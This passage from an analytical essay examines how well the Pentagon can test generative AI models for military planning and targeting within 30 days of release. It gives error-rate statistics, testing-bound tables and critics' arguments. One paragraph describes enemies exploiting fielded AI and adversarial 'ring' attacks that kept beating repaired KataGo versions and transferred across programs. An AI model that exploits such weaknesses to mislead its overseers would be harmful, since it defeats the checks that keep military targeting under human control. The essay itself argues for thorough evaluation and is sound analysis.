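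However, the staff has to know that the new model is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, testers would need to grade about 3,800 plans from each model, using separate missions. Without such a comparison, the staff could not tell whether a newer model would instead add 300 wrong recommendations a month. The staff can also learn from faults that appear in use only if somebody records them, and three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether monitoring would continue.

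Kane and Chaudhry argue against fielding models before anyone has identified how they fail. They agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, but object that the department did not build up its evaluation staff and equipment to match. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so the old habit of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works. Fluent recommendations with exact coordinates may lead officers to trust a model too much, and after a few bad surprises they may stop using it altogether, in which case the rushed deployment would have gained nothing.

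Their figures on reliability are less convincing than their argument. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark asked models to answer from memory, whereas Maven gives a model documents to work from. Newer models with the right documents may do much better, or may fail in other ways. The missing evidence is a published error rate for the tasks that Maven's users give it.

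An enemy can also learn from watching the software in use, which is another reason for caution. Even without a copy of the software, an enemy in a campaign of 13,000 strikes can see which decoys drew fire and which real launchers escaped, though it cannot easily tell what caused each mistake. In the strategy, Hegseth proposes to counter this by updating software faster than the enemy can adapt. The Go results give some reason to doubt that this is enough, because new versions of the ring attack kept beating repaired versions of KataGo. The attack also worked on other developers' programs, so replacing one company's model with another's might leave a weakness in place.

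### What testers could show in 30 days

Suppose that a company releases a language model and a staff wants to use it for drafting courses of action 30 days later. Installing it on a classified network takes five days, and reviewing the results at the end takes another five. That leaves 20 days for tests. If every test passes, the 3/n rule gives these upper bounds on the failure rate, at the usual 95% confidence level:

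| Check | Cases in 20 days | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A plan validator on 100 computers, at ten minutes a plan | 288,000 | 1 in 96,000 |
| Ten officers who grade plans for eight hours a day, at half an hour a plan | 3,200 | 1 in 1,067 |
| The same officers, with their time split among ten kinds of mission | 320 for each kind | 1 in 107 for each kind |

The first result covers only the rules in the domain model, such as fuel limits and protected airspace. Officers must judge whether a plan makes military sense, and tests that rely on their judgment support a much weaker bound. If each of the 342 targets struck on an average day in Iran had needed one such plan, a month of testing without a failure still could not rule out a bad plan about every three days, before any review by staff. The bounds also assume that the test missions resemble the real ones and that no enemy has chosen the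 missions.

A month without failures is unlikely, and one failure among the 3,200 graded plans weakens the bound to 1 in 675. If the company repairs the model halfway through the 20 days, the officers have a new program to test and ten days left. That is enough time to grade 1,600 plans, which gives a bound of 1 in 533 if none fail. If the officers run each mission ten times because the model's answers vary, the 3,200 plans cover only 320 missions.

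A month of testing is more useful for deciding where to use a model first. In that time, testers could establish that a new model seldom breaks a written rule, and they could find any fault that spoils one plan in a hundred. That might be enough for summarising supply reports or drafting plans that officers will study closely, but not for a tool that proposes hundreds of targets a day to people with minutes to check each one.

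The Pentagon could also start testing earlier. The strategy counts the 30 days from a model's public release, so testers would have three times as long if suppliers handed over their models two months before release. Meanwhile, a staff could keep drafting plans with the old model and run the new one on the same missions in the background, so officers could compare the two before anyone acted on the new model's proposals.
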